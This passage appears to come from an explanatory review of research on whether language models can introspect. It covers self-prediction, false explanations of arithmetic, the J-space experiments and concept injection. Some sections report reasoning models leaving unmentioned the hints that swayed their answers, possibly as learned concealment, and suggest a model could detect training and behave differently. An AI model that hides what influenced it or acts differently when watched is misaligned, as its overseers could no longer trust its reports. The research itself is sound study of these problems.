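
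Later work found the same kind of harm on other tasks. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), Tianshi Zheng and colleagues tested 16 models on tasks that required them to pick up a pattern from examples. Models generally did better when they answered directly. The researchers suggested that models are poor at putting such patterns into words, and that the extra text disrupts what they picked up without words by separating the examples from the answer. Also in 2025, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found simple problems on which some models became less accurate the longer they reasoned. One asked how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but included an irrelevant probability, and some models were more likely to be distracted by it when they reasoned longer.

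Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these experiments, and verbal reasoning usually helps a great deal with mathematics and programming. The models were reasoning about letters, faces and fruit, not about themselves. The results show that words can interfere with a model's processing, which must be true for James's difficulty to apply to machines, but they do not show how much a model would disturb its thinking by trying to observe it.

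### Borrowed words and borrowed theories

A language model learns to write about inner life from people's descriptions of their own. It can learn that "I pictured the house" often follows a question about memory just by predicting what a person would write, without having anything like a picture itself. Its descriptions of itself can therefore be fluent and appropriate but ungrounded, meaning they would have been the same whatever was going on inside the network.

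In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One group of calculations estimated the total while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and the model combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. They found no sign that it had added the numbers that way.

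The model seems to have done what Roberto did when he explained his choice of stockings by a brightness that had played no part in it. But it may instead have done what Swati did when she took a question about her choice as a request for a good reason. People who ask "How did you get that?" often mean "Show me how to do it", and a schoolbook method is a helpful reply. Either way, someone who had read an arithmetic textbook could have given the same answer without knowing anything about the model's own calculations.

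A borrowed theory can also be correct. A model trained on text about transformers may correctly write that it processes text in layers, as most other language models do. It could have learned this without examining itself, just as people learn from books that they have a liver.

Human words may also fit the model's states badly. A model may have states that no person ever needed a word for, and it may use words such as "bored" that correspond to nothing in it. Even in people, these words are often more useful for dealing with a mind than for explaining how it works. A friend who hears "I'm tired" knows to stop asking for favours but learns very little about the brain. Minsky (1984) made a similar point about icons on a computer screen, which show how to use something but not how it works.

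Titchener's critics suspected that his laboratory had taught its observers to find sensations. Developers can similarly train a model to talk about itself in a particular way, for example to express uncertainty about whether it has feelings. So when a model claims or denies having an inner state, this may reflect its training, even if the statement is true.

Unlike Titchener, researchers can measure or alter a state in a model and then reward the model for describing it correctly. This training might teach the model to apply human words to states it actually has, or to use new words where people have none. Researchers would still need to test whether the model could describe states it had not practised on.

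### What would count as introspection in a machine

*What forms could introspective systems take?* (Kammerer and Frankish, 2023) proposes studying all the ways a mind could introspect instead of only the human way. It defines introspection as any process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a form it can use to control its current behaviour. For example, a man who notices that he is about to start an argument can leave the room. The definition covers both a monitor that detects beliefs directly and Carruthers's system, which interprets one's own mind the same way it interprets other people's.

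Kammerer and Frankish describe three ways in which introspective mechanisms could differ:

- A mechanism can be more or less direct. A mercury thermometer responds directly to the temperature, while a weather app displays it after a long chain of intermediate steps.
- Its output can be more like a sensation or more like a belief.
- It can be more or less flexible, depending on how far the rest of the system can change the way it works.

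Combining these possibilities produces forms of introspection that nobody attributes to people. A creature might be unable to sense its anger directly, but have an unconscious system that detects its raised voice and other people's alarm and makes it literally see red. Creatures could also differ in which of their states they can tell apart. People cannot introspect how much energy a thought uses or whether they acquired a belief before the age of 12. But computers routinely monitor how much memory they are using and when a file last changed, so a machine could plausibly observe such things about its own mental states.

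Kammerer and Frankish note that a machine exposed to attack might benefit from several independent introspective monitors watching the same process, because an intruder would have to deceive them all. They also expect machines that talk mainly to other machines to need fewer human concepts. These examples make it more plausible that other minds could introspect without the poor vocabulary and missing records that limit humans. They are weaker evidence about existing machines, because these mechanisms may not have been built.

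In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, Daniel Stoljar objects that the definition is too broad to guide research. He compares the project to a science of everything that could happen on a Tuesday, in which studying a hundred events would teach nobody anything about the next one. He would limit introspection to conscious states and to processes different from those a creature uses to learn about the conscious states of others.

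The second restriction is useful for testing machines. Without it, a language model that reread its own answer and inferred that it had been uncertain would count as introspecting, even though it could do the same with another model's answer. Under the first restriction, no one could say that a model introspects without knowing whether it is conscious. Kammerer and Frankish reasonably avoid this problem by including states that work like mental states, whether or not they are conscious. Researchers can accept this broader definition and still require a process that works only in the model's own case.

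Dołęga's *Models of introspection vs introspective devices* tries to place two formal models on Kammerer and Frankish's map. One is a pair of small neural networks. The first learns to detect a faint stimulus. The second compares the first's input with its output and bets high or low on whether the first is right. Dołęga classifies this model as indirect, inflexible and closer to producing beliefs than sensations.

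In the other model, introspection is a decision about a noisy signal. A faint pain may produce a strong internal response, or a strong pain a weak one, and the person says "pain" when the response passes some threshold. Dołęga found that this could count as direct, because the pain itself produces the response, or as indirect, because the person has to infer from the response whether she is in pain. So we can't always place a theory precisely on the map. Language models would probably be hard to place too, since a model might use stored results from its earlier calculations and also draw conclusions from the text it has written.

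Dołęga suggests adding reliability to the map, along with how much introspection distorts the states it represents. Kammerer and Frankish had already mentioned that mechanisms could also vary in accuracy, so the suggestion adds to the map more than it corrects it. The addition matters because two machines could have equally direct access to their own states and still differ greatly in how often they describe them correctly.

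The dispute over definitions also affects what researchers should conclude from a model's activations. They can train a small program, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the model's answer is correct. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the answer's accuracy, but the model may not be able to use that information when asked how sure it is. The researchers have learned about the model from outside, as a doctor learns about a patient from a brain scan.

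Suppose the software then gives the probe's result to the model as text. Kammerer and Frankish say that a scientist who studies her own brain images is not introspecting, because present technology would not usually give her the information in time to control her behaviour. Stoljar finds this reason baffling, since faster technology would not turn reading a scan into introspection. A probe can already deliver its result before the model writes its next token, so a model that used the result might be introspecting on Kammerer and Frankish's definition. It would not be introspecting on Stoljar's definition, because it could use a probe on another model in the same way.

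If a copy of a paused system reads a file of the original's activations, it is an outside observer with unusually good evidence, though it may repeat the original's mistakes because it has learned the same theories about itself. If the software instead loads the saved state into the copy and runs it from there, the copy can use that state in whatever way the original could. The copy's report would be a form of retrospection only in this second case.

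Browning and Veit, in *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs*, warn that a machine could match people on a test of introspection and still work very differently. Researchers can ask what an animal's ability evolved to do, but machines have no evolutionary history. Browning and Veit suggest asking instead what kind of introspection a machine would need for the purpose its designers gave it. A model trained to predict text and answer questions might benefit from knowing when it is likely to be wrong, but it is less obvious how it would benefit from knowing how it adds.

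According to *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023), tests also have to separate introspection from response habits and from skill at the task itself. A model that wrote "I am sure" after every answer would seem to know itself well on an easy test, where nearly all its answers were right, and badly on a hard one.

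## Whether language models know themselves better than an outsider does

When a language model describes itself correctly, it may have guessed, repeated something from its training text, or drawn a conclusion that any reader of its answers could have drawn. Researchers disagree about whether drawing such a conclusion counts as introspection. Their standard example is a model that works out its own sampling temperature from its answers.

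### Guessing the temperature

Temperature is a setting in the software that picks each token. The software raises the network's probabilities to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model has written "The elephant was", and the network gives "grey" a probability of 80% and "purple" 20%. A temperature of 1 doesn't change these probabilities. At 0.5 they become 94% and 6%. At 2 they become 67% and 33%, so the model writes "purple" more often.

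Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, explained temperature to a model, had it write a short sentence about elephants, and asked whether its own temperature was high or low. The model could answer correctly by considering how odd its sentence was. They counted this as a minimal form of introspection. Their definition requires a self-report to be accurate and to be caused in the right way by the state it describes. Here the temperature made the sentence odd, which led the model to its answer. Another model's story about how it had composed a poem described what a human poet might do, and they did not count it as introspection.

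Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) replied in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that anyone who read the sentence could have drawn the same conclusion. They would call a process introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They limit the outsider's computation because an outsider with enough of it could analyse the whole network, and then no model would have an advantage.

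When models were asked to write a crazy sentence and then judge their own sampling temperature, they tended to report a high temperature even when it was low. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its text.

This was a fair test, because a model could in principle have had an advantage over an outside reader. The software applies the temperature after the network has finished its calculation, so the network never receives the setting. But the network did compute how likely each token was, and its stored results, which a reader doesn't have, may preserve some sign of this. If so, a model could detect that its sentence was full of words to which it had assigned low probabilities, much as a speaker notices having said the wrong word. The models either had no such information or did not use it.

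In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova makes a related objection to Comsa and Shanahan. Someone who introspects a headache cannot be right that somebody has a headache but wrong about whose it is. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model that judges its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote lacks this immunity, because it could make the same judgment about a sentence that another model wrote.

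Zakharova also argues that language models cannot introspect at all because they lack a lasting subject. Successive replies in a conversation are separate processing events, which may take place in different data centres. A report on a state from a few tokens ago needs something that connects the state to the report, and a transformer's stored results can provide that connection. But the objection is harder to assess because no experiment on the accuracy of self-reports can show whether those stored results amount to a subject.

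Comsa and Shanahan's definition comes close to a test of whether a report is grounded. Song and Lederman's group also considers whether asking the model has any advantage over asking somebody else. Their stricter definition could exclude a model that has a private but unreliable way of detecting its own states, like Byrne's clairvoyant, whose method nobody else can use. A model that fails a comparison with an outside observer may therefore still have inner access, but one that passes has information about itself that the observer could not work out.

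### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of this kind in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character or whether it would choose a short-term or long-term option. Then they trained a different model on the same record of the first model's behaviour and had both predict the first model's answers to new questions. Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers correctly about 49% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly about 32% of the time.

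Both models had learned from the same examples, so the difference cannot come from Llama having seen more of its own behaviour during that training. The researchers also used further training to change a model's behaviour, and its predictions shifted toward the new behaviour even though they had not trained it to make new predictions. If the model had only memorised a description of itself, its predictions would still have matched the old behaviour.

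The most likely explanation is that the model works out what it would answer and then identifies the requested feature. Asked for the second letter of the animal it would name, it internally arrives at "lion" and writes "i". No outsider can do this without a copy of the model. But the model may not have had any animal in mind before the question. In that case the detection condition fails, as it does for the shopper who has no preference between two shirts until her companion asks. Self-prediction also failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a longer piece of writing.

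In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested 21 models without training them to predict themselves. They used pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". Researchers can measure a model's preference directly by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the tokens of each sentence. If the first sentence is 20 times as probable as the second, the model has a strong preference for it. Researchers can also ask the model which sentence is better.

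If a model answers by introspection, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a similar model. The models generally judged grammar well, and their answers agreed to some extent with their own probabilities, but they agreed about as well with the probabilities of a model that had nearly the same knowledge. The same was true when the researchers asked which word was more likely to come next. This second task was a more direct test because the researchers asked about the probabilities they were measuring, whereas a model could reasonably judge a sentence to be grammatical but improbable.

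| | Self-prediction | Grammar judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A different model, trained on the first model's behaviour | A very similar model, with no special training |
| What the design rules out | An advantage from having seen more examples of the behaviour | An advantage that comes only from how alike the two models are |
| What it leaves open | Whether a more similar outsider would have done as well | Whether training would have produced an advantage |

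The two results are compatible. Models may need training before they can use any privileged access to such facts. Or Llama may have predicted itself better than GPT-4o did only because the two models differ in design and training. An experimenter could test the second explanation by training a close relative of Llama to predict Llama's behavior.

The experimenter would then have to decide how similar the outside model should be to Llama. An exact copy of Llama would predict Llama's behavior as well as Llama does, because it would perform the same calculations. This problem doesn't arise when testing people, because no outsider has the same brain as the person being tested. The claim that a model knows itself "better than an outsider" means little until the experimenter specifies how similar the outsider is and what data it has been given.

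### How a model says it adds

A person may predict her own choices well and still be wrong about how she makes them. The clearest case of this kind of error in a language model is Claude 3.5 Haiku's false explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the network used two paths instead. One worked with rough sizes, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, and had in effect memorised that a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close enough to 92.

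In the model's explanation, the ones are added first and the tens are added after the 1 is carried, but the network used two paths in parallel. This mismatch is unsurprising given how the model learned. It learned to explain carrying by predicting people's explanations, and it learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, using whatever method worked. This training did not reward it for making the explanation match the method.

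This example covers only one sum in a small model from 2024, and the model may have taken the question as a request for a good method. If the model had written out the carrying before answering, the same explanation could have been true, because the written steps would have been part of the calculation. An explanation that a model gives after a calculation it didn't write out therefore deserves less trust than steps it wrote while calculating, though those can mislead too.

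### Hints that go unmentioned

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. Researchers use hints to test how much this writing leaves out. They first ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it picks, say, B. Then they ask again, adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model now picks C, the hint has probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the hint appears in the written reasoning.

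Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out just to be brief.

Newer models do better, but unevenly. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 reasoning models with published weights. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint in about 40% to 90% of cases. They were least likely to acknowledge being swayed by a user's opinion or by pressure to be consistent with an earlier answer. In a second paper, Young used three programs to judge whether a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Their overall rates for the same texts ranged from about 70% to 83%, so small differences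 between studies mean little.

Like the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study, the hints were an influence that went unmentioned. But nobody had asked the models what influenced them. The models reason mainly to reach an answer, so a model could use a hint without mentioning it and still admit to it if asked. It could also have learned in training that graders prefer answers that seem to rest on the subject matter, in which case omitting the hint would be closer to concealing it than to being unaware of it.

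A model's admission that it used a hint is also weak evidence of introspection, because an outsider who saw the professor's opinion in the question and a matching answer would suspect a connection too. A score of 90% therefore shows that a model's reasoning is fairly candid, which is useful for monitoring, but not that the model has observed what changed its answer.

### Preferences that researchers put there

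A better test uses influences that no outsider could guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) created such influences by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices about things such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated weights. With flats, for example, natural light might count three times as much as quiet. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

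The researchers then asked the models how much each feature mattered. The models' answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that guided their choices. After the researchers trained the models to report their weights accurately for some kinds of choice, the correlation rose to about 0.75 on kinds not covered in the training. This is close to the figures that Morris and colleagues had found for people choosing homes, although those people had formed their preferences differently.

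Common sense cannot explain this result, because the weights were random. The result is some of the best evidence that a model can describe what drives its own choices, and it makes the addition example look less typical. It may also be easier to report how much a feature matters than to explain how a calculation works. People in the home study likewise reported their weights more accurately than they described how they combined them.

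But the study does not show that the models could report their weights more accurately than an outsider could estimate them. A statistician could calculate the weights from the choices in the training examples, probably more accurately than the models reported them. The models may have done something similar during training, storing "quiet matters little" as a fact while they learned to choose noisy flats. If so, they would repeat that fact when asked, without drawing on the process that produces their choices.

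Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing the part of the network that makes the choices. If the model's reports changed to match its new choices, they would be grounded in that part. The model would be reciting if it now chose quiet flats but still reported that quiet mattered little.

### The part of the network that a model can report

People can report some of what goes on in their brains but not the rest. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic presented evidence of a similar division inside the company's Claude models. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes working unconsciously and in parallel. According to the theory, a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a small shared workspace, where all the processes can use it.

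Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns of activations that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it then does. They calculated how much a small change to the activations at one layer would alter the model's scores for each possible token, either immediately or later in the text, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. Suppose one pattern raises the score of "soccer" by 2 in each of three texts, while another raises it by 3 in one text and not at all in the other two. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1, so it is the better sign that the model is generally ready to say "soccer". Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian, so the researchers named their method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the part of the activations that a few of these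 patterns can account for.

The J-space is small. In the Claude models studied, it never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and it typically held about 25 word patterns at a time. Many of these were related, such as "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) put the number of separate ideas nearer to six in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

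To test whether reports depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They also split fuller patterns for various concepts into the part inside the J-space, about 6% or 7% of each pattern, and the rest. Swapping only the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5% of trials, and in none once the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

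The remainder is active. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. In another experiment, they used text with lines of uniform length and replaced every number in the forties with one in the sixties.

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
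| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Give the number of characters in a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text, breaking lines at the right length | Correct | Correct |

The model has to use the passage's language to continue it and the line length to decide where to break the line, but it does both without relying on the J-space. When the researchers completely suppressed the strongest J-space patterns, the model could still classify the mood of a sentence and find facts in a passage, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost nothing.

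### Results without processes

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can report the intermediate results of their thinking, such as a picture of monkeys, but not the processes that produce them. The J-space also seems to hold intermediate results rather than processes. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model has "spider" in its J-space before it answers "8". If the researchers replace "spider" with "ant", it answers "6". While another Claude model, Opus 4.5, worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. These are the results of each step, but the readings don't show how the model added 4 to 17.

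This would help explain the false account of adding 36 and 59. If a model can put only the results of its steps into words, it has to get its description of the steps from somewhere else, and its training text contains one. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with people, who can introspect on slow, step-by-step thinking but often invent explanations for the rest, as in the choice-blindness experiments. They add that nobody has yet adequately documented the same split in the J-space.

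The results for small numbers, however, differed from those for other concepts. Swapping France for China in the J-space usually changed the model's answers about the country's capital or language, but swapping one number word for another often had no effect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that their lens does not capture the patterns it uses for them. They also did not look for the rough total and the last digit that Claude 3.5 Haiku used, so the link to that example is only a plausible guess.

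What is available to the model also changes with the task. When the model was only continuing the text in lines of even length, no count appeared in the J-space. When someone asked for the length of a line, the count appeared while the model was reading. A person who turns her attention to her breathing likewise becomes aware of something that was already going on. But asking a model what it has in mind may put it there. The model could then report the line's length correctly but be wrong about whether the count had been available to it before the question.

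Descriptions of experience also depend on the J-space. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally uses the language of feeling and sensation. With part of the J-space suppressed, it wrote just as fluently but in a flat, mechanical way. The same thing happened when it described a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The J-space therefore seems to supply experiential language about anybody, as one would expect of a model that learned such language from human writing. The change in the model's descriptions of itself does not by itself show that the richer descriptions report something in the J-space.

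### Doubts about the workspace

The lens finds patterns by their effect on what a model says, so we should expect these patterns to affect what it says. The evidence that they do more than that is stronger when the model never says the word, as with "spider". The sport experiment is weaker evidence because the researchers read the lens immediately before the answer, when the model may just have been preparing to write "soccer" rather than reporting an earlier thought. In a separate experiment, they added a pattern while the model was still reading the question. The model could often name the concept later, which requires some access to an earlier state.

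The newsletter *The Intrinsic Perspective* attacked the study in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, calling the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), states that the experiments do not show that Claude has experiences. The objection would be serious if that were their aim. The study's narrower claim, that reports depend on a small part of the activations, would have been false if swapping the other 93% of a concept's pattern had worked just as well.

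The lens is also limited to naming concepts that correspond to a single token. It shows "prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in a text, as two separate words, and it may miss other ideas entirely. It also lists concepts without showing how they fit together. For example, it can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that the spider has eight legs. At some points the researchers could not make sense of the words it produced.

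Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some of a model's internal patterns are specially available for report and reasoning, but doubt that the study proves these patterns form a single workspace. Patterns that help with arithmetic and patterns that help with stories might reach the output by separate routes, and the lens would detect both because both affect future words.

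Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how models work internally, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. Swapping patterns had only a weak effect on what the model reported thinking of. The experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic did not work, perhaps because Nanda's version had mistakes or the model was less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate step, so those results did not show that the model was using the intermediate step. Nanda still found the original evidence for some kind of working memory convincing, but the evidence for the finer details comes mostly from one company's staff studying its own models.

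Even if a model can report the contents of its J-space, it does not always do so. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the beginning of its reply so that it picked the option it had earlier rejected. Immediately afterward, the word "BUT" was prominent in the J-space. Yet the model went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases, and it never argued for its first choice.

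Someone reading only the conversation would not have known that anything was wrong, but the researchers found signs of a conflict in the model's activations. An outsider who can read a model's activations may therefore sometimes learn more from them than from the model's descriptions of itself. In this experiment, though, the model was continuing an answer, not describing its state, and it might have reported the conflict if asked.

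## Whether language models can detect changes in their own internal states

Researchers who ask a model about its own state usually have no independent record of that state to compare with the answer, but they can get one by causing the state themselves. In concept injection, they add the pattern for a known concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask it whether it notices anything. The text of the conversation never mentions bread, so reading it doesn't reveal which concept the researchers chose, or whether they injected one at all.

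### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used the method on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. It has four steps:

1. Type "Tell me about bread" and record the model's activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average from the activations for bread. What remains is the pattern for bread.
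3. Explain to the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. On injection trials, add the bread pattern to the same layer while the model reads the question and answers it.

Suppose the layer had only two activations. If they are 5 and 2 for bread and both average 3 for the other words, subtracting the averages gives a bread pattern of (2, −1). At a strength of 2, the researchers add (4, −2), so a layer that would have passed on (1, 4) passes on (5, 2) instead. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

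A "yes" on such a trial could come about in several ways, so Lindsey set four criteria for calling a report introspective.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | A model claims to know something it does not know |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different report | A model correctly says it is a transformer, but only because its training taught it to |
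| Internality | The state affects the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written | A model rereads its answer, sees that it keeps mentioning bread, and concludes that something is wrong |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state before or while it reports it | A model that researchers have pushed towards the word "love" begins "I am thinking about" and ends with "love" |

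The researchers worded the question to meet the last criterion. If they had asked "What are you thinking about?", the bread pattern could have produced the answer "bread" just by making that word more likely. It does not make "yes" more likely as directly. Lindsey still regards this as only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state.

### What the Claude models reported

In this 2025 experiment, a model succeeded on a trial if it said that it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect one.

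Lindsey tested whether the injection simply made the model more likely to say "yes" by injecting the same patterns during unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" any more often. The model might also have said "yes" because that let it write about the injected concept, such as bread. But when Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

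The model failed on most trials. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", it once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could make it write about vegetables instead of answering the question. Detection also depended heavily on warning the model about injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers looked introspective.

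Another experiment tested whether models use information about their earlier states without being asked to introspect. Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey wrote "bread" as its answer. Asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. It did so less often if Lindsey had injected the bread pattern while the model was reading the sentence. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to check a word against results stored before the word appeared. When it accepted "bread" as its own, it made up a reason why the word had come to mind, like people fooled by a switched photograph.

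Lindsey also asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums. Their activations matched the aquarium pattern more closely than when they were told not to think about aquariums, though the match was above normal in both cases. This shows some control over internal states but perhaps not introspection, since a person can picture an aquarium on request without observing herself do it.

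### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest models that anyone can download. The rates in the first two rows are for the layer where each model did best and exclude incoherent answers.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
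| Claimed to detect an injected thought | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Claimed a detection when there was no injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Lindsey's 20% for Claude counts only trials on which the model also named the concept, so Qwen's 53.9% does not mean that it did better than Claude. Thirty trials without a false alarm also do not rule out occasional false alarms, since a model that raised one in every 15 trials on average would still have about a one in eight chance of raising none in 30.

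Lederman and Mahowald found no relationship in meaning between an injected concept and a model's wrong guesses about it. If the model could detect the content of an injected thought, its wrong guesses should at least be close, such as "toast" for bread. Instead, they tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the concept was. Qwen is especially likely to produce "apple", which it gives a probability of 97% when the prompt is just "Name a word".

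Even a correct answer may not show that the model detected which concept was injected, because the bread pattern makes it more likely to write "bread" in any context. Lederman and Mahowald therefore tried to change how often a model named the concept without changing how often it detected the injection. In one experiment, they made the model acknowledge the instructions with "Bread" instead of "Ok". At one layer, this raised how often Qwen named the concept correctly from 6% to 24%, whereas the largest increase in detection at any layer was from 23% to 34%. In another experiment, they stopped the injection just before the answer began. Qwen detected the injection almost as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle and later layers.

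Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, and that the continuing injection sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word. The timing of the answers also supports this. Qwen's first token often showed whether it would claim a detection. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones between about 15 and 43 words in, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this process to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people make up explanations for what they cannot observe.

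A model may still have some information about what was injected. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it read an earlier part of a conversation. By default, the model almost always denied that anything had happened. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's choices among the nine concepts then carried 1.05 bits of information about the right one, out of a possible log₂ 9, or about 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injected pattern could leave a trace that favours the right word without the model recognising the trace as a thought.

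Their own results also show that these models can be prone to answering "yes". With injections at many layers, Qwen said that another model had received an injected thought as often as it said it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than either of these, so it probably does detect some of them, but the main reported detection rates are likely too high.

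### Asking where instead of whether

In smaller models, the tendency to say "yes" can explain the whole result. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured how injections into Llama 3.1 8B changed the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", before the scores are turned into probabilities. The strongest injection at the lowest layer moved the gap towards "yes" by 3.19 points when the question was about an injected thought, and by 3.22 points when the question was unrelated, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

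Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that a model cannot answer correctly just by favouring "yes". They injected a concept while the model read one of ten sentences and asked which sentence it was. Llama was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came at later layers, which leave less of the network to process the change. So the model had usable information about the injections that its "yes" and "no" answers did not reflect.

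In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed models' activations in two ways that don't represent any concept. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate, so at a rate of one half it might turn 2, 4, 6, 8 into 0, 8, 0, 16. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each activation. The researchers disturbed the activations for one of two sentences and asked eight models which sentence it was. All eight were at least about 80% accurate once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%.

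At the disturbance strengths the researchers went on to use, the models still answered simple questions, such as which sentence was about animals, with at least 95% accuracy. This suggests that they weren't just choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question. Most models could also tell when a single sentence had been strongly disturbed, and further controls ruled out a general tendency to answer "yes". Two Qwen models showed some ability to tell dropout from noise without seeing examples. They did better as the disturbance grew stronger, but only when the options were "dropout" and "noise" or similar words, not unrelated labels such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". Some developers use dropout only in training, so a model that recognised it could learn that it was being trained and behave differently.

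These tests may be easier than they look. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of the model Olmo 3 32B with those of a probe reading its activations. They used nine sentences, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | not reported |
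| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A probe can partly locate a disturbance that researchers injected into a network with random settings, even though the network has learned nothing. This is possible because attention carries traces of the disturbance to later tokens. Training makes these traces much easier to read and teaches the model to turn them into an answer. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that a model may be able to locate a disturbance without being able to report anything else about its own processing, such as how it reasoned. The ability is also fragile, since the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they injected the disturbance at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

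### How a disturbance becomes a report

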